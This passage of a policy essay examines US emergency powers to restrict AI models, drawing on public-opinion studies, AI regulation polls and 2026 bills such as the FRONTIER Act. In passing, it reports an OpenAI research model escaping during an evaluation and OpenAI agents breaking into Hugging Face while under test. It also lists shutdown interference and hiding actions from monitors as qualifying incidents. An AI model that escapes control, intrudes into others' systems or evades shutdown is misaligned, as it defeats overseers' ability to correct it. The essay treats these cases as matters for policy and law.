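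OpenAI itself has asked for stricter laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that in September it asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, independent assessments and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. An evaluation before deployment would not have caught the research model, which OpenAI never meant to deploy and which escaped during an evaluation.

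## Surveys and experiments on public acceptance

A court can rule that an order is lawful, but it cannot make people accept it. How much acceptance matters depends on how much a measure relies on other people's cooperation or support. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 relied on very little, because one company could switch off two models. A voluntary review of new models works only if developers submit them, and a duty to report near misses works only if engineers admit them. A law or emergency power with a sunset clause lapses unless legislators, who answer to voters, renew it.

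Public opinion therefore mainly affects whether measures last. Disclosure depends most on the staff of a few AI companies, whom pollsters have hardly studied.

### Emergency approval and willingness to be vaccinated

*Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people think less of a product because it came through an emergency procedure. On July 9, 2020, five months before the first vaccine authorization, 1,971 US adults each chose one vaccine or neither from five pairs of hypothetical vaccines. They also rated how likely they were to take each one. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the vaccines, including whether the FDA had fully approved the vaccine or only authorized it for emergency use.

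Emergency authorization lowered the chance that someone chose a vaccine by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1 to 4) and the share willing to take it from 57% to 55%. Other features mattered much more. Raising effectiveness from 50% to 90% increased the chance of choosing a vaccine by 16 points, and a recommendation from the CDC instead of President Trump increased it by 9.

The experiment may understate the effect of emergency approval because every description stated the vaccine's effectiveness and rate of side effects. When a real vaccine gets emergency authorization, people are unsure whether such figures are right.

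The volunteers were also judging imaginary vaccines. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, studied what people did after the Pfizer vaccine won full approval on August 23, 2021. They used the earlier US trend and vaccinations in Britain to estimate how many vaccinations to expect over the next two and a half weeks. First doses were 16% below the estimate. If emergency status had been the main thing deterring unvaccinated people, first doses should have risen.

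The number of doses that completed a course was 77% above the estimate. Bailey and Wilson suggest that approval may have persuaded people who had doubts after their first dose. But many Americans had started vaccination in early August as the Delta variant spread, and their second doses were due three or four weeks later, so some of the rise would probably have happened without approval.

### Do people mind when a president acts alone?

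Political scientists disagree about whether Americans object to unilateral action as such. Reeves and Rogowski's *Unilateral powers, public opinion, and the presidency* found low and stable support for presidents' unilateral powers in four national surveys. For *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), they then ran an experiment in which about 1,700 adults read about three invented presidential candidates with no stated party. One wanted to allow medical marijuana, one to cut corporate taxes and one to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidate would "work with Congress to pass a bill", and others that he would "act without Congress and use the powers of the presidency".

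| Policy | Change in support for the candidate when he acts alone | Change in approval of how he handles the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | −12 points | −19 points |
| Corporate taxes | −9 points | −12 points |
| Troops to Eastern Europe | −3 points (could be chance) | −6 points |

When the candidate acted alone, respondents were also roughly 20 to 25 points less likely to think that the candidate respected the rule of law. The penalty was largest among people who agreed with the policy. Opponents already disliked the candidate, so the method made less difference to them.

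Christenson and Kriner (2016), in *Americans’ partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns*, found almost no penalty for acting unilaterally. They told half their respondents that President Obama was pursuing his real effort to cap student loan payments through legislation, and the other half that he was acting unilaterally. Support was 73% for legislation and 71% for unilateral action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Democrats were much more supportive than Republicans, but neither group cared about the method. An experiment on immigration gave the same result.

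Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement. Respondents who know only the policy and method of "Candidate Jones" give the method a lot of weight, whereas those who read about Obama already have an opinion of him. The wording also differs, since "act without Congress" sounds like a snub and "work with Congress" sounds cooperative. Reeves and Rogowski have a different explanation. They think presidents avoid acting alone when they expect a backlash, so experiments based on real presidential actions leave out the cases people would resent most.

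Christenson and Kriner's design is the closer match to an order to stop an AI model, because that order would come from a president whom people already like or dislike. A later experiment, Goehring and Lowande's *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking* (2024), also supports them. It showed 4,350 people a policy of either Obama or Trump on one of 15 topics. Respondents who read about an executive order were less likely to think the president respected the rule of law, but they approved of him just as much.

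The policy's results affected approval more than the method used to make it. Goehring and Lowande recontacted their respondents and told some that the policy had failed and others that it had succeeded. Approval of the president's handling of the issue was 6 points lower among those told it had failed, though the follow-up reached only about 45% of the original sample. Voters would also find it hard to judge AI safety policy by its results, because a catastrophe that an order prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

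*Executive Power in Crisis* (Lowande and Rogowski 2021) reports the only one of these experiments conducted during a real emergency. On March 30, 2020, more than 8,000 adults judged 11 possible responses to COVID-19, such as banning travel between states. Half read that Trump had signed an executive order, and half that Trump and Republicans in Congress had passed a law. The two groups' judgments were almost the same for nearly every policy. The largest difference was 5 points in favour of the executive order, for forcing companies to make medical supplies at set prices. People in places with more cases were no more tolerant of executive orders than people elsewhere.

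This suggests that the public would not punish a president for using an order in an AI emergency, but it does not show that the public would reliably check abuse. About a third of respondents supported dissolving Congress until members could meet safely, and slightly more supported delaying the 2020 election. The comparison may also have been too weak to reveal a preference for legislation, because a law passed by only one party has less claim to broad consent than a bipartisan one.

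Concerns about procedure seem to affect public opinion only when someone appeals to them. Christenson and Kriner's *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (2017) found in five experiments that objections from Congress reduced support for unilateral action by the president, especially when members argued that the president was taking over Congress's role. This fits Ferejohn and Hills's argument that law gives a president's opponents something to agree on. However, members of Congress may never learn of an "is informed" letter, in which case they could not object to it.

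Almost all of this research is American. One exception, *Respect the Process*, reports experiments in the United States and Egypt. In both countries, executives lost approval even among their own supporters when they bypassed the legislature. This agrees with Reeves and Rogowski's findings and suggests that the dislike of unilateral action is not limited to people living under the US Constitution.

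### Being heard before an unwelcome decision

Notice-and-comment rulemaking gives people a hearing, which an emergency order usually does not. The psychologist Tom Tyler thought a hearing affects whether people obey. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of punishment. Residents' views of legitimacy depended more on whether officials treated them fairly than on whether they got what they wanted.

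Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested in a laboratory how having a say affects people's sense of fairness. Some students could give their opinion before an experimenter set their work target, some could do so only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who never spoke. An agency that issues a rule first and invites comments later may therefore gain some acceptance, even if it ignores every comment. This makes a feeling of fairness poor evidence that a hearing had any influence.

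There is less evidence that fair treatment changes what people do. Paternoster and colleagues (1997) studied men whom the Milwaukee police had arrested for assaulting their partners. The men who thought the police had treated them fairly were less likely to commit further violence, even though presumably none of them had wanted to be arrested. However, this may be because calmer men both get better treatment from the police and reoffend less. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed research of this kind and found that perceived fairness and compliance usually go together, but that nobody had established that one causes the other.

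Findings about arrested men may also not apply to AI companies. Anthropic thought the June order was unfair but obeyed it within hours because disobeying would have been a crime. Fairness is more likely to affect what companies volunteer, since it is hard to punish a company for keeping quiet about a problem officials don't know about. If Tyler is right, for example, small developers will be slower to cooperate with the unpublished federal framework, which only leading companies could comment on.

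Publishing the criteria for a decision may also make people less likely to judge its fairness by their politics. Doherty and Wolak (2012) found that when a procedure is clearly fair or clearly unfair, people judge it much the same whether or not they like the result. When the procedure is ambiguous, they tend to call it fair if it produces the policy they prefer. An order with no published standard is highly ambiguous, so people will probably judge it by whether they like the result.

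### Who Americans want to regulate AI

Results from polls on who should regulate AI vary widely, largely because the polls offer different choices. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters did not offer independent experts as an option (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults to choose between federal and state government (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, let people choose three bodies from a longer list (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

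| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should take the lead on regulating AI | Federal 52%, state 15%, not sure 33% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Which three bodies people most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, a new agency like the FDA 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organization 21%, none of those listed 17% |
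| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI | In order: international scientific organizations, national regulators, independent scientific organizations, tech companies |

The tech industry came first in the Fox poll but well behind independent experts in Navigator's, even though Navigator's respondents could each make three choices. Some Fox respondents probably chose the industry because they wanted people who understand AI and saw no other way to choose them. Opinion may also have turned against the companies in the ten months between the polls. Gallup (2026) found that most Americans have little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that this trust had fallen.

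Only the Fox poll compared support for the president and Congress, and voters preferred Congress by more than two to one. But the question was about overseeing AI in general, and voters might answer differently about a dangerous model that had to be stopped immediately.

People can prefer Congress without trusting it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds of whom doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents had doubts, while Republicans, whose party held the White House, were divided. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in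 *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party would handle it better. About eight in ten still considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The Bryson Gillette survey comes closest to asking about testing before release. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The second most popular approach was regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, which companies must test before selling, and the third was regulating it like software, which companies can mostly release without approval. Many respondents evidently supported both of these approaches, so they may have been agreeing with anything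 that sounded responsible. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in that group too. Respondents had also read that critics warn of "extreme risks" before they answered. The survey is decent evidence that people want more caution but weak evidence that they want any particular procedure.

Most Americans support regulating AI, but fewer consider it a top priority. Navigator found that 66% of Americans, including 61% of Republicans, want more regulation of AI. Only 21% put AI among the five issues that the President and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation, though AI's share had tripled in ten months. A legislator deciding whether to renew an AI law would have more to fear from voters now than in 2025, but less than when voting on the cost of living.

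No one has surveyed the public while an AI system was causing serious harm. Annenberg's second round of interviews, which ran from June 16 to July 19, 2026, happened to begin four days after the government shut down Anthropic's two models. In that round, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65% in the spring, a change within the margin of error. The share who said it had done too much stayed at 8%. These results show no backlash against the shutdown, the most forceful US action against an AI company so far, but Annenberg did not ask about it and many respondents may not have heard of it.

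A better test would describe the same shutdown to all respondents and randomly vary its basis, such as a private letter, a published safety standard or a specific statute. Researchers could also give AI developers the same descriptions and ask whether they would report the next flaw they found.

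## Proposals for emergency powers set out in law

Critics of the June 2026 shutdown objected mainly that it lacked criteria, evidence and a right of appeal. Congress could supply all three by writing a standing emergency power for AI into law, much as Menon suggested for finance. Several proposals from 2026 show what such a power might contain, though no official has used any of them on an AI model.

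### The bills and the November elections

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model in an emergency. It would also require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the largest to hire licensed outside verifiers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced.

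Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical means to slow them down or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to slow down or shut off their systems.

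Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler followed with the American AI Security Act on September 18. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, and that the agency would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills does not describe any emergency power to stop a model that does badly in these tests.

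None of the three had become law by early December. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to advance. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Senators were negotiating a separate draft that, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

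Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for legislation. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that a bill must still survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the bills with Republican sponsors have an advantage.

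The elections may make it harder to pass the part of the FRONTIER Act that would override state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Roll Call reports that the override would last three years, though the July text gives no end date. Many Democrats dislike the override, as do the groups that signed a September letter to Senate leaders, including the AI policy group ARI (2026). The groups asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, and wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards.

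The remaining proposals appear in publications rather than bills. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls for mandatory risk assessments, third-party testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes published criteria for restricting a model. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for a new review agency with a range of remedies.

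### What an emergency power has to settle

The table compares the four proposals that describe emergency orders in most detail.

| Part | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Atlantic Council | Rasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of catastrophe | Incident that has already happened | Broad, ongoing harm | Credible, acute threat |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then written finding | Determination that the incident occurred | Written finding | 72-hour review, then independent validation |
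| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | BIS, if CAISI finds a danger | New independent agency |
| Notice to company | Yes, with a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent | None required | Period set in published criteria | Not specified |
| Remedies | Full or partial restriction | Proportionate, up to shutdown | Suspension, which an appeal could narrow | From a patch to an emergency order |
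| Time limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | Lapses without a written determination in 30 days |
| Disclosure | Congress within 3 days; final orders public | Report to Congress, no deadline | Congress within 48 hours | Unclassified findings |
| Appeal | Hearing first, courts later | Reconsideration, then appeals court | Process set in published criteria | Court review |
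| Sunset clause for the power | None | None | None | Congress must reauthorize the agency |

The choice of trigger largely determines whether an order can prevent a catastrophe or only limit one. Under the Kill Switch Act, an order requires an incident, such as unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. Some near misses also count as incidents, including a system interfering with a shutdown order or hiding its actions from monitors. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke into Hugging Face. It defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applies once the agents have got out.

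The FRONTIER Act allows emergency powers to be used on a forecast that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports the same figures in a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked to Politico. The FRONTIER Act's power also covers the development and internal use of a model, so it could have applied to the research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

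The emergency power applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, so a growing number of dangerous models will fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

Under the Atlantic Council's much stricter proposal, the government could suspend public access to a model only after a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm." This would prevent many unwarranted suspensions, but officials who must wait until harm is under way cannot prevent the first catastrophe.

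The proposals also differ in how far they separate the person who judges the danger from the person who gives the order. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can ignore the advice. The Atlantic Council would let BIS restrict a model only after CAISI had found a danger. This would provide some protection, though both bodies belong to the Commerce Department. Rasser prefers an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms. Those terms would help only if the courts let Congress limit the President's power to remove the leaders.

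Rasser's agency would have 72 hours to check a reported danger before it imposed a temporary remedy. This check could take less time than the developer's months of testing because the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already held from a 30-day review before release. Without those results, three days would probably be too short.

Rasser would match the remedy to the problem:

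- For a narrow way around the safeguards, the company would fix the flaw and monitor use.
- For a model that gives moderate help to criminals, it would narrow access and keep better logs.
- For a high-risk capability with weak safeguards, the agency would restrict access until the company reduced the risk.
- For an acute threat to national security, it would issue an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act has no such ladder, but an order can be limited to particular users, uses or means of access, or to the time when a safeguard is missing. Officials could stop a model from writing code for attacks without cutting off a hospital that uses it for paperwork. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department restricted users by nationality because it was using export law.

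In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado suggests that the government first disclose a flaw to the company in confidence and allow a set time for repairs, as security researchers do with ordinary software. Maldonado would also require officials to show that the dangerous ability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models. This is a version of Hoefer's incremental-risk test, and a serious drawback is that once one careless developer had released a dangerous ability, officials could no longer restrict it in anyone else's model, even if further releases would give it to many more people.

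Maldonado proposes that testers evaluate a model before its developer publishes the weights. This requires a duty that applies before any emergency.

Time limits and appeals work together to check emergency powers, but neither House bill handles both well. The Kill Switch Act sets no limit on how long an order lasts. A company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The FRONTIER Act limits how long each order lasts, with a maximum of 45 days for a provisional order. With few exceptions, however, no court may review a provisional order unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one.

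Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them any number of times by making a new finding. A 45-day provisional order, a final order and three renewals could keep a model off the market for 405 days.

### The June shutdown under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force when Amazon warned officials about Fable 5, it would not have slowed the government down, because its emergency orders bind companies as soon as they receive them.

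| Date | What happened | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon warns officials privately | Amazon could do the same, but Anthropic's outside verifier could also check the claim |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials allow 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Officials give notice and a chance to fix the flaw, or explain in writing why there is no time |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A letter without details of the danger reaches Anthropic | The order describes the danger, its preliminary basis and the conditions for lifting it |
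| June 15 | No public account of the evidence | Deadline for sending the order and its basis to four congressional committees |
| June 22 | Private negotiations continue | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| June 23 | A customer sues | The court must turn the case away, unless it challenges the Act itself under the Constitution |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls in return for promises | Commerce must lift the order if its conditions are met, and publish its reasons |
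| July 27 | | The order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

The proposal would have changed events most on the afternoon of June 12, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to determine that Fable 5 presented an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. The public evidence falls far short of showing such a risk. The government's suspicion about a China-linked group might have supported a stronger case, but Lutnick would have had to state at least the preliminary basis for that suspicion.

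Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, might not have been enough. The Act excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic could also have argued that the Act covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A court would then have to decide whether an answer anyone can get from a rival's model is publicly available.

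Lutnick could still have issued the order, because nobody outside the department checks a preliminary determination before it takes effect. The Act also sets no minimum notice period, so a phone call with a 90-minute deadline might have satisfied it.

A hearing might not have ended the shutdown sooner. Commerce would have had to prove its case, but it could have taken 30 days after Anthropic's request to decide, and the actual controls lasted only 18 days. Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted, which requires a written decision within 14 days. An application on June 13 would have required a decision by June 27.

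By the end of June, Commerce would have had less room to bargain, because the Secretary would have had to lift the order once the danger had passed, whether or not Anthropic made promises about its future models. Some of those promises may be useful, but a company that can't sell its product will agree to many things that have little to do with the original danger.

The Act would also have stopped the department from using an export-control letter for the same purpose, because it makes its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick referred to foreign military intelligence in his letter. A Secretary who gave that as the reason, without mentioning catastrophe, might be able to avoid the Act's limits entirely.

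The other designs would probably have led to a milder result. The Kill Switch Act would not have authorized an order, because no qualifying incident had occurred. Rasser's agency would have had until about June 15 to check Amazon's claim. If it agreed with Anthropic that the flaw was narrow, it would have required a repair and monitoring. The Atlantic Council accepts that the government might still have restricted the model under the Council's proposed rules, but expects that Congress would have seen the evidence within two days.

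### Building capacity before the law changes

All these designs need people who can judge a model quickly, and the government has few of them. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year.

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that the executive branch should act first. They expect Congress to legislate eventually but think waiting would be a mistake, because a new danger could arrive before a law takes effect and a law works badly if nobody is ready to carry it out. They would start with voluntary reviews by CAISI, expand its staff, and develop tests for open-weight models, whose safeguards an attacker can remove.

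Leicht and Phillips-Robins' argument is strongest for biological threats. Within weeks, software companies could repair many of the weaknesses that Mythos found. Vaccines, protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens take much longer, so an official who begins preparing when a dangerous model appears has lost most of the useful time. Unprepared officials may then have to choose between banning the model and accepting the danger. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect intelligence agencies, which tend towards secrecy and central control, to take over if civilian agencies lack the skills.

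They admit that a voluntary system has a weakness they call "governance by streetlight", in which officials respond to dangers they happen to hear about while companies can conceal the rest. The executive branch can hire testers without a new law, but it generally cannot make companies report what they know, as the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents showed. A later administration can also undo the work. Rasser notes that CAISI's task has already changed with the administration, and therefore wants Congress to protect its funding and independence.

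*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that even people who doubt that strict rules are needed yet should support building governments' capacity to regulate. Winter and Bullock think AI might transform society within ten years, but that nobody can predict which powers governments will need. They therefore recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend generously on the capacity to regulate well later. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about delay supports this approach, provided that officials use the time to learn.

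Winter and Bullock support immediate laws requiring companies to report on their most advanced models and protecting employees who warn the government about serious dangers. They estimate that the reporting rule President Biden's administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They would also let an agency decide which models the law covers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

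They argue that even a 5% chance of making the transition to advanced AI go better would justify the expense. At that probability, spending $84 million on CAISI for a year pays off if success would prevent at least $1.68 billion in harm, slightly more than the FRONTIER Act's threshold for catastrophic damage. Nobody knows whether the probability is near 5%, but the potential harm is so large that even a much smaller chance could justify the cost.

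Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. They accept that some catastrophes would require fast executive action, but cite the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as a warning that officials may use such powers to punish opponents. Better testing and reporting increase the government's ability to protect people without giving it much more power to threaten them.

Even without a new emergency power, officials can improvise one, as the June export-control letter showed. A narrow statute could reduce their freedom to punish a company if it replaced such improvised powers, but would increase that freedom if it merely added to them. The exclusivity clause is therefore one of the most important parts of the FRONTIER Act, even though the clause has a gap.

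### Objections and replies

The Cato Institute expects that any agency deciding which models are safe will serve favoured companies and punish disfavoured ones. It considers retaliation especially likely because AI models can produce speech. Even so, it thinks the government's present ad hoc system is worse than formal licensing, because a licensing agency would have to publish technical reasons that companies and scientists could challenge, which officials did not do in June. Cato opposes FDA-style approval but wants Congress to pass a narrow law with clear limits.

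The FRONTIER Act protects companies from retaliation less than it appears to, because it might rule out a quick court order like the one Anthropic won against the Defense Department in March. A court could hear an early constitutional challenge to the Act or to the Secretary's authority, but perhaps not a claim that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish a critic. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days without issuing a final one, the company might never get a ruling. Congress could fix this by allowing immediate review of retaliation claims.

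Emergency powers may also outlast the emergency, as some of the FDA's pandemic authorizations have. Neither House bill has a sunset clause. Requiring a new finding every 90 days makes it harder to keep an order in force out of habit, but the same Secretary makes each finding. Rasser's requirement that Congress reauthorize the agency would force legislators to examine how it had used its powers, but a divided Congress might fail to renew those powers just before they were needed.

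Another objection is that safety rules protect the companies that ask for them. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) argues that established companies can afford government approval much more easily than start-ups can. Lyons also doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe, since its behaviour varies across an almost endless range of uses. Lyons would rely on companies' own caution, as when Anthropic held back Mythos, and on lawsuits over any harm. But a less careful company might not have held Mythos back, and lawsuits would come too late to prevent the harm.

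David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture has some merit, because a power to block training could stop a newcomer from overtaking Anthropic while Anthropic kept selling its existing models. But a waiting period after each much stronger model would first affect the leading companies, including Anthropic.

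Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside verifier. That would spare start-ups the greatest expense. The emergency power has no revenue threshold, which is sensible because a small company's model can be just as dangerous.

Rasser answers the objection that a statutory agency could be captured by industry by pointing to June, when one company's private report led officials to shut down another company's product without an independent check. Rasser concludes that an agency would carry strictly less risk of capture. That is too confident, since a permanent agency would deal with the same few companies every week and might come to share their views. To limit this risk, Rasser would fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, make staff wait before taking industry jobs,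 and use several competing outside testers. The agency would also have to publish unclassified findings, so a rival or a journalist could compare how it treated two companies with similar flaws.
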